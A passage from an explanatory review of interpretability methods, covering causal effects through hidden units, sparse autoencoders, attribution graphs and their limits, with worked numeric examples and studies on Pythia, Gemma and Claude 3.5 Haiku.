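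However, a bottleneck meets only one of Halpern's two conditions. Lowering x1 from 1 to 0.8 changes the pair (h1, h2) from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.3, 0.3), and changing the pair to (0.5, 0.5) would change y from 1 to 0. Both links hold, but x1 has no effect on y near this input, because it moves h1 and h2 by the same amount and y depends only on their difference. As in the bomber's case, everything passes through one point, here the pair, but x1 can't put that point in every possible state.

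The other condition holds if A is the entire input, because every activation vector the layer can produce comes from some input. But then the chain shows only that the input as a whole affects the output, which was already known.

A bottleneck carries the input's entire effect, so if the analyst patches in its whole vector from a changed input, the output is exactly what the changed input would have produced. For the same reason, the patch explains little. Mueller and colleagues describe full layers as opaque because they encode many features and play many causal roles, and recommend them mainly as a starting point for finer analysis. An analyst who knows only that x1 acts through the pair (h1, h2) can't tell that the two units have opposite effects. Whether networks contain bottlenecks that people can interpret is an open question.

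### Total, direct and indirect effects

The phrase "x1 changes y through h1" can mean two different things. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, separates them with the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy raises the risk of clots. The pill's total effect on clots therefore depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant, whereas its direct effect is a more stable biological fact.

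For an original input x, a changed input x′ and a unit h, the effects are

total effect = y(x′) − y(x)

direct effect = y(x′, with h kept at h(x)) − y(x)

indirect effect = y(x, with h set to h(x′)) − y(x)

Pearl calls the last two "natural" effects, because h takes a value it would have on one of the two inputs. He distinguishes them from controlled direct effects, where the analyst holds h at any chosen value. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed can't block a direct path.

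When x1 falls from 1 to 0.8, the indirect effect through h1 is −0.2, the direct effect is +0.2, and the total effect is 0. "Direct" here means any effect that doesn't pass through h1, including the effect through h2.

Natural effects are hard to measure in medicine because they require observing the same patients with and without the treatment. An analyst can run a network on the same input as often as necessary. Activation patching measures the indirect effect if the patched value comes from x′. Ablation generally doesn't, although its effect is often called an indirect effect too. For m = min(1, h1), ablating h1 to zero lowers m by 1, but the indirect effect of lowering x1 to 0.8 is zero.

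To show that the input affects the output through a particular unit, an analyst needs the indirect effect for the same change in the input, whereas showing that the input changes the output at all requires the total effect. At (1, 0.5), x1 affects y through h1, but small changes in x1 have no total effect on y. Hitchcock notes that people's causal judgments are sometimes about a single route and sometimes about the net effect of all routes. Analysts should therefore specify which they mean and preferably report both.

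The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in this example, but they don't always. Pearl describes a drug that works only with aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The direct effect is zero, because an untreated patient takes no aspirin and the drug does nothing without it. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treatment works. A network that multiplies two activations can behave the same way, so finding no direct or indirect effect doesn't rule out a total effect.

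Hitchcock isolates a route by holding the intermediate steps on all other routes at their actual values. In the example network, holding h2 at 0.5 while x1 falls to 0.8 lowers y to 0.8, so the route through h1 is active. Doing the same for the hiker means supposing that the boulder never fell but is still one meter from the hiker's head. The hiker would then see no falling boulder, fail to duck and die, so the boulder's fall would seem to have saved the hiker's life. Hitchcock rejects this scenario as too far-fetched. The corresponding combination in the example network is possible, because the input (0.9, 0.4) produces both h1 = 1.3 and h2 = 0.5.

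### Tracing the causes of a feature

If an early unit's effect doesn't carry through to the output, a search based on the output will miss that unit, even if it helps explain how a later unit works. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. When a text contains a list numbered "1:", "2:" and "3:", the model predicts "4".

Samuel Marks and colleagues, including Mueller, had already traced this prediction back through sparse autoencoder features. They found that it combined two mechanisms, one that copies earlier elements of a list and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. In their graph, the second mechanism started at a layer 3 feature with no incoming edges, so the graph didn't show how the model recognized a sequence.

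Mueller repeated the search with the same method but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output. There were nearly 600,000 candidate features, too many to ablate one at a time, so he used a method based on integrated gradients to estimate the effect of setting each to zero.

The new graph contained structure that the original had missed. Features in layer 0 that detect particular numbers feed features in layer 1 that detect sequences of numbers in any order. Those feed features in layer 2 that detect increasing sequences. Another chain runs from features active on all commas, to features for commas in lists of numbers, to features for both the commas and the items in such lists. The graph also suggested that the layer 3 feature deals mainly with numbers rather than sequences in general.

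This case shows that a search based only on effects on the output can miss how a feature arises. It is weaker evidence that the chain was broken, because the number detectors may have affected the prediction by just less than the original threshold, and Mueller doesn't report their effects on it. He also labeled the features by hand, and the case covers only one feature in a small model. Some features in the new graph, such as those active on numbers inside citations, may reflect the chosen texts more than the general mechanism.

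### Are links worth keeping when the output doesn't respond?

Mueller recommends keeping at least some links that have no measurable effect on the output. The hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, but any explanation of why the hiker ducked must mention it. Similarly, the number detectors explain how the succession feature arises, whether or not changing them would alter the prediction.

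Hall's finished essay offers a philosophical basis for this view. It distinguishes two kinds of causation, dependence and production, and defines production as one event helping to bring about another. Hall argues that production is transitive and dependence isn't. In one of his examples, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. The June fire depends on the rain, because otherwise there would have been no forest left to burn, but the rain didn't produce the fire.

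In a network, the closest counterpart to production is probably a contribution. At (1, 0.5), x1 contributes 1 to the activation of h1, and h1 contributes 1.5 to y, even though h2 cancels the effect of x1. The analogy is loose, because Hall doesn't allow the absence of an event to produce anything, whereas a unit that is off or negative can be essential to a network's output. Contributions also vary with the choice of baseline. Dependence is easier to test, because the analyst can change the input and check the output.

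The better argument for keeping such links is the practical one that they help predict how y responds to larger changes in x1. Suppose an analyst finds that y doesn't respond to x1 near (1, 0.5) and drops the links from x1 to the hidden units. The analyst would then wrongly expect y to stay at 1 as x1 falls to 0. An analyst who kept the links would know that the cancellation ends when h2 turns off. Mueller similarly recommends keeping some of these links when the goal is to predict how a model will generalize, but considers effects on the output sufficient for pruning or editing the model.

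Keeping every link would make the graph unreadable. Mueller therefore suggests using varied texts, so that features relevant to only a few of them drop out, and testing the resulting explanation on different data. He also advises treating each edge as a local claim. Edges from A to B and from B to C should not count as evidence that A affects C unless the analyst has tested that too.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, tried to avoid the problem by looking for complete paths. They split each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 parts and removed connections one at a time, provided the model's top prediction stayed the same. They then looked for paths that remained for texts requiring a skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence, but not for altered texts that didn't require it. Removing these paths from the pruned network reduced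 its agreement with the original predictions from 100% to at most 8%, compared with 18% to 30% after 500 random removals.

This is weak evidence that the paths are specific to a skill. The network had already lost most of the connections it could lose without harm, so removing almost any of the rest would do damage. Removing the paths for one skill also ruined predictions on texts chosen for the others. Chen and colleagues attribute this to complex skills building on simpler ones, but it would also happen if most predictions needed the paths. The pruning step still evaluates connections one at a time, so it can discard a connection whose effect happens to cancel out on a particular text.

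## Can such chains be traced through a language model?

Tracing a chain from a prompt to an answer requires intermediate units that people can interpret, and single neurons in language models often don't qualify. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes many of them as polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many neurons.

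For example, three concepts can share two neurons if each has its own direction: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation changes when any of the three concepts appears, so there is no simple description of what moves it or what it does. If only one concept is present, the two activations together still identify it. If all three are present at full strength, their directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts occur together.

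### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the vector x of a language model's activations at one layer and one token, and rewrites it in three steps:

1. An encoder gives every feature a score, p = Ex + b.
2. A selection rule turns the scores p into coefficients z, most of which are zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum, x ≈ Dz + c.

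Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the feature's coefficient is its activation. Training reduces the difference between x and its reconstruction. One public autoencoder for Pythia-70M has 32,768 features for 512 activations and keeps only 16 features at each token.

Selection rules include ReLU, which keeps every positive score; TopK, which keeps the k largest positive scores; and JumpReLU, which keeps each score that exceeds the feature's own threshold. The choice of rule matters a great deal when an analyst changes a feature.

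Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each block of a language model consists of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons. The transcoder's features together approximate the output of the MLPs instead of rebuilding the activations at one layer. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. This shortens the chains because a concept that persists through many layers needs only one feature. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token.

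### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph links the features at one layer to those at later layers. Suppose there is one sparse autoencoder before a block and another after it. Raising the coefficient of an earlier feature moves the activations along that feature's direction, a column of D. The Jacobian J of the block converts this into a change in the next layer's activations, and the next autoencoder's encoder E converts that into changes in its features' scores. The table of all the links is therefore

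W = EJD

Each entry of W is the derivative of one later score with respect to one earlier coefficient. The chain rule gives this derivative as a product, with the earlier feature's direction at one end and the later feature's encoder at the other.

In the example network, let (x1, x2) be the earlier activations and (h1, h2) the later ones. Suppose an earlier feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). At the input (1, 0.5), the Jacobian maps this direction to (0.6 + 0.8, 0.6 − 0.8) = (1.4, −0.2). If a later feature's encoder subtracts h2 from h1, the link between the two features is 1.4 − (−0.2) = 1.6. Raising the earlier feature's coefficient by 0.1 then raises the later feature's score by 0.16.

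Ameisen and colleagues calculate their links a little differently. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features and hold the attention patterns and the normalization of the activations at their values from the original run, which makes each feature's direct effect on later features linear. They also multiply the strength of each connection by the earlier feature's activation, so that the links into a feature add up to its score. Each link therefore measures how much the earlier feature contributed to that score, rather than a rate of change like an entry of W.

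The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the possible next tokens, and for the errors that the transcoder makes. With the errors included, the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly. This is no evidence that the mechanisms match, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its MLPs and without these corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. (They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

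Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. To score a node's influence on the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, multiply the edges along each path from the node to the output, and add up the products. In the example network at (1, 0.5), x1 would get a score of 2/3 and x2 a score of 1/3, even though small changes in x1 don't affect y. Pruning by this score keeps links whose effects cancel, as Mueller recommends, but the score doesn't show that they cancel.

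Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and lowers the share of behavior explained by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group similar features. They do this by hand because they found no automatic method that was good enough.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Because addition has only two inputs to vary, Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and map which sums activated each feature, much as Pomerleau mapped hidden units against the position and orientation of a road.

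One path in the graph computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a feature that is active when the two endings occur together, and this feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths carry the approximate size of the two numbers to a feature for sums of about 92. The paths meet at features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

The step that recognizes "6 and 9" may look redundant, but the network can't do without something like it. If a feature received the two numbers directly, its score would be a constant plus one term for each number. It would follow that

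score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" needs both scores on the left to be positive. At least one score on the right then has to be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model needs an intermediate step to avoid this.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting each group of features to the negative of its original value and recording the effect on later groups and on the answer. Suppressing the feature for either last digit shut down the rest of the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the size features did the reverse. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the answer was 91, so they advise against overinterpreting the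 exact numbers.

These tests are better evidence for the two separate paths than for the individual edges. The features are never negative in normal operation, so flipping their signs puts the model in an artificial state. The tests usually change several features at once, and Ameisen and colleagues typically report the range of layers with the largest effect. The tests also keep the attention patterns fixed, which excludes any effect of the features on attention.

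Their broader measurements are mixed. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes predicted by the graph's model pointed in roughly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

ht0324, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, reviews a companion paper that applied the method to other tasks. In one, the model activates features for Dallas, then for Texas, and combines Texas with "capital" to answer Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changes the answer to Sacramento. This is a stronger test than suppression, since general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the one answer that the graph predicts. However, it tests the link from the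 state to the answer. Testing the link from Dallas to Texas requires changing the Dallas features.

### When features switch on and off

An attribution graph normally rests on the assumption that an intervention doesn't change which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this assumption on five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair covering two successive layers of a small Pythia model. For 512 tokens from separate texts, Li removed each active feature at the earlier layer, one at a time. The set of active features at the later layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair.

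The example network shows why this matters. Suppose an autoencoder for (h1, h2) has one feature for each hidden unit and keeps only the larger score. At the input (1, 0.1), the scores are 1.1 and 0.9, so only the first feature is active. If an intervention lowers x2 to −0.1, the scores become 0.9 and 1.1 and the two features trade places:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients before | 1.1 | 0 |
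| Coefficients after | 0 | 1.1 |
| Predicted with the original selection | 0.9 | 0 |
| Predicted with a new selection | 0 | 1.1 |

Both scores changed by only 0.2, but both coefficients changed by 1.1. In the Pythia pairs, features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients, averaged over the cases where the selection changed. At the median, such a feature's coefficient changed about six to ten times as much as its score.

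Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, including inactive ones, and then applies the selection rule again. Li measures the error of a prediction as a fraction of the size of the true change, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, the median error fell from 0.739 with the original selection to 0.121 with the new selection. The prediction would be exact if the block responded linearly to the intervention, so the remaining error comes from the block's nonlinearity.

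A control experiment shows that repeating the selection is essential. When Li kept the original selection, the error over three strengths of intervention was 0.564. Predicting every feature's score but comparing it with the cutoff from before the intervention only reduced the error to 0.516, while making a new selection reduced it to 0.033. Whether a feature is selected depends on its score relative to the other features' scores, which the intervention also changes. Choosing the inactive features closest to the cutoff identified 43% of those that switched on, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase identified under 3%. Ranking them by predicted score, which reflects both closeness to the cutoff and predicted increase, identified 85%.

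The improvement shrinks for larger interventions. When Li removed all 16 active features on the same pair, the margin graph did slightly worse than the standard one, with an error of 0.670 against 0.631. The method was also slower at getting the coefficients for 48 interventions at one token, taking 10.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor, compared with 2.9 for running the block again for each intervention.

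In a sixth pair of autoencoders, which used ReLU, removing a feature still switched another on or off in 69% of cases, but the features that switched made up only 5% of the squared change. The standard graph's error was 0.075, and selecting again reduced it to 0.022. A ReLU coefficient is already close to zero when its score is about to become negative, so it doesn't jump when the feature switches off. In the example above, ReLU would keep both features, and their coefficients would move smoothly from (1.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 1.1).

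The two kinds of autoencoder also differed in their training, but the jump follows from the selection rule. JumpReLU, which Ameisen and colleagues use, also jumps, from zero to the feature's threshold. Li didn't measure how often these jumps occur, and they may be less common because JumpReLU features don't compete for a fixed number of places.

### Better features, worse outputs

One would expect a better prediction of the features to give a better prediction of the output. Li tested this with prompts such as "The doctor near the cabinets", after which the model should prefer "is" to "are". For each intervention, Li wrote the predicted coefficients into layer 4 of Pythia-70M and let the model finish its computation. The error is the difference between the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb and the change that the intervention really caused:

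| Coefficients written into the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Predicted with the original selection | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| True coefficients | 0.269 |
| Predicted with a new selection | 0.285 |

Even predictions made with the true coefficients were worse than predicting no change, so inaccurate coefficients can't be the main problem. The cause is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the features don't reproduce. Li's test held this error at its value from before the intervention, but in the model the intervention changes it too.

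The two-feature autoencoder has the same problem. At the input (1, 0.1), the activations are (1.1, 0.9) and the reconstruction is (1.1, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.9). The intervention changes the activations to (0.9, 1.1), and y goes from 0.2 to −0.2. If we use the correct new coefficients but keep the old error, the activations become (0, 1.1) + (0, 0.9) = (0, 2), and y is −2. If we keep the original selection instead, the activations become (0.9, 0) + (0, 0.9) = (0.9, 0.9), and y is 0, much closer to the correct −0.2.

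In the real network, the reconstruction error similarly offsets most of the jump in the features. Without this offset, the median change in the activations from features switching on or off was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the intervention across the five TopK pairs. The standard graph has an advantage in this test because it ignores the jumps. The test covers one pair of autoencoders and only one task, because Li excluded a second task that the model usually failed.

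The same compensation affects longer chains. Li tried to predict the features at layer 5 of Pythia-70M from interventions at layer 3. Passing the change through the features at layer 4 gave an error of 0.884 with the original selection and 0.996 with the true coefficients. Passing on the predicted change in all the activations there, including the part that the features miss, gave an error of 0.053. A chain can therefore predict the final effect accurately if it uses all the activations in the middle layer, but, as with patching a whole layer, this doesn't show which features there carried the effect.

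### Links that depend on the autoencoder

The features also depend on how researchers trained the autoencoder. Li trained several on the same layers of the same model, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Only 20% of the feature directions at the earlier layer closely matched a single direction in another autoencoder. Li could reproduce 57% of one attribution graph from another by combining several features to stand for each one, but only 22% by pairing them one to one. (These are shares of the squared size of the links.)

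The cutoff for counting a feature as active also affects how closely two graphs match. One graph's links between its active features were 85% reproducible from all the features of the other autoencoder, but only 47% from its active features. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up about three quarters of the difference. Two graphs may therefore differ in which features are active even when they describe much the same connections.

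In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) argue that training a separate autoencoder for each layer also creates unnecessary links. One autoencoder may represent a concept with a single feature while the next splits it into several, so the graph shows a branching that isn't in the model. Their *Staircase* autoencoders reuse the features of earlier layers and add new ones. To compare designs, the researchers remove the links between two layers, starting with the weakest, and measure how much the model's output changes.

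The new design scored about 60% better than ordinary TopK autoencoders across the MLP blocks of a toy model, relative to the number of possible links. But it has more possible links, which makes this relative score easier to improve. Its unadjusted score was better in the first of the model's four layers and worse in the other three.

### Reading a feature from its weights

An attribution graph describes one prompt. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead compare a feature's weights with the model's own weights, which are the same for every prompt. Like Lehky and Sejnowski's receptive and projective fields, the encoder and decoder describe two sides of a feature. For each token t in the vocabulary, Liu and Deng calculate

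input score = the feature's encoder weights · the embedding of t

output score = the feature's direction · the output weights of t

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The direction first goes through the model's final normalization. A high input score means the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high output score means the feature makes the token more likely to come next. For instance, one feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "cold".

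Liu and Deng count a list as coherent if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and the scores are concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models had coherent output lists, mostly in the early and late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, coherent input lists were common in early layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the network, while coherent output lists became more common toward the end. The shares depend on Liu and Deng's thresholds, but the pattern of output lists across layers held when they varied the thresholds.

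They then took features with coherent output lists and removed each one on the prompts that activated it most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than removing another feature of similar size did. A direct effect on that token was already predictable from the weights, so the experiment mainly confirms that later layers don't cancel it. It doesn't test the input lists, because removing a feature can't show what activated it.

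Token lists also omit a feature's effects on attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and attends most to the closest matches. A feature's direction can change the query, which affects which earlier tokens the current token attends to, or the key, which affects how strongly later tokens attend to the current one. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's direction by the next layer's query and key weights to find features that strongly affect either one.

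Removing these features changed attention far more than removing comparable ones. Across models and layers, the median ratio of the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 for queries and from 9 to 37 for keys. In the Gemma models, features with coherent token lists generally had weaker links to attention than other features. A feature with an incoherent token list may therefore still have a clear role in directing attention.

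This matters for the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, which take the attention patterns as given. One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that made the model attend to it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces "B" to the marked option without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct.

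*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns as interactions between features and adding the results to the graph. Another method, ACC++, does not use replacement features. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, it needs only one forward pass to find the signals that make a head attend to a particular token.

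### What the features leave out

The reconstruction error also limits how far back an analyst can trace a chain. Error nodes in an attribution graph feed other nodes but have no inputs, so tracing back along a path stops when it reaches one. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the rest came from error nodes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a deliberately garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

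An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well on average can still describe their changes badly. The Pythia-70M autoencoders at layers 3 and 4 left only 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained, yet changes in the unexplained part determined whether Li's predictions of the output were accurate.

A graph of active features also leaves out the inactive ones, which can matter to an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are suppressed when it recognizes a name, so explaining why it answers a question requires explaining why those features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest searching for features that a single ablation would switch on, and Li's method of selecting again predicts which features those are at the next layer.

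Features can also be too narrow to explain a general ability. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Grouping related features by hand makes a graph readable, but different members of a group may be active on another prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues call their circuits a partial description of the model's computation, because the graphs contain error nodes and the published diagrams usually show only some of a graph's features. A diagram for an addition problem, for example, may omit the features that only indicate that the prompt is a math problem, even though the computation depends on them.

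Researchers have adopted the method despite these gaps. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that builds attribution graphs for publicly available models, and said the graphs partially reveal the steps a model takes. Teams from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, then replicated and extended the work. Commenting on the results, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology because both fields study mechanisms that nobody designed.
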